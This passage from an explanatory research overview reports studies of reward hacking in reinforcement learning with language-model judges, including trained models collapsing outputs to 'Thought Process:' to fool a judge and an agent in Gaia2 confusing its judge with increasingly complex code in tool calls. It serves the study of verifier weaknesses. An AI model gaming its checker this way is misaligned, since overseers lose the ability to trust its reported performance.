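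Mistakes that the worker can trigger on purpose are much worse. In another experiment, the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. One language-model judge had such a flaw without anyone planting it. It tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and after training, 94% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

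*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains why only some of a judge's flaws matter. Training can reinforce a trick only if the worker happens to try it and the judge rewards it. A measure combining these two conditions predicted, with an AUROC of 0.974, which flaws the worker would exploit. The judge's overall accuracy was not a useful predictor (AUROC 0.379), so a high score on a fixed test set doesn't show that the judge will hold up during training.

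Agents find such tricks too. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to confuse the judge into passing its tool calls by putting strings of increasingly complex code in them. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this problem during training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the verifier had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

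A stronger critic is therefore a much better teacher, but still not a safe one. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) also found that the worker generally gained more from a more capable verifier, and that the best verifiers came from a different model family than the worker. It used the verifier's uncertainty about each token instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

Training only on a critic's verdicts can work for a while. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a model proposed ideas for improving machine-learning programs, and its rewards came from a fixed critic that never ran them. The ideas still improved, but training lasted only 40 steps in one of the main experiments. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their weak verifier, performance on a separate medical benchmark rose until step 200 but had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450.
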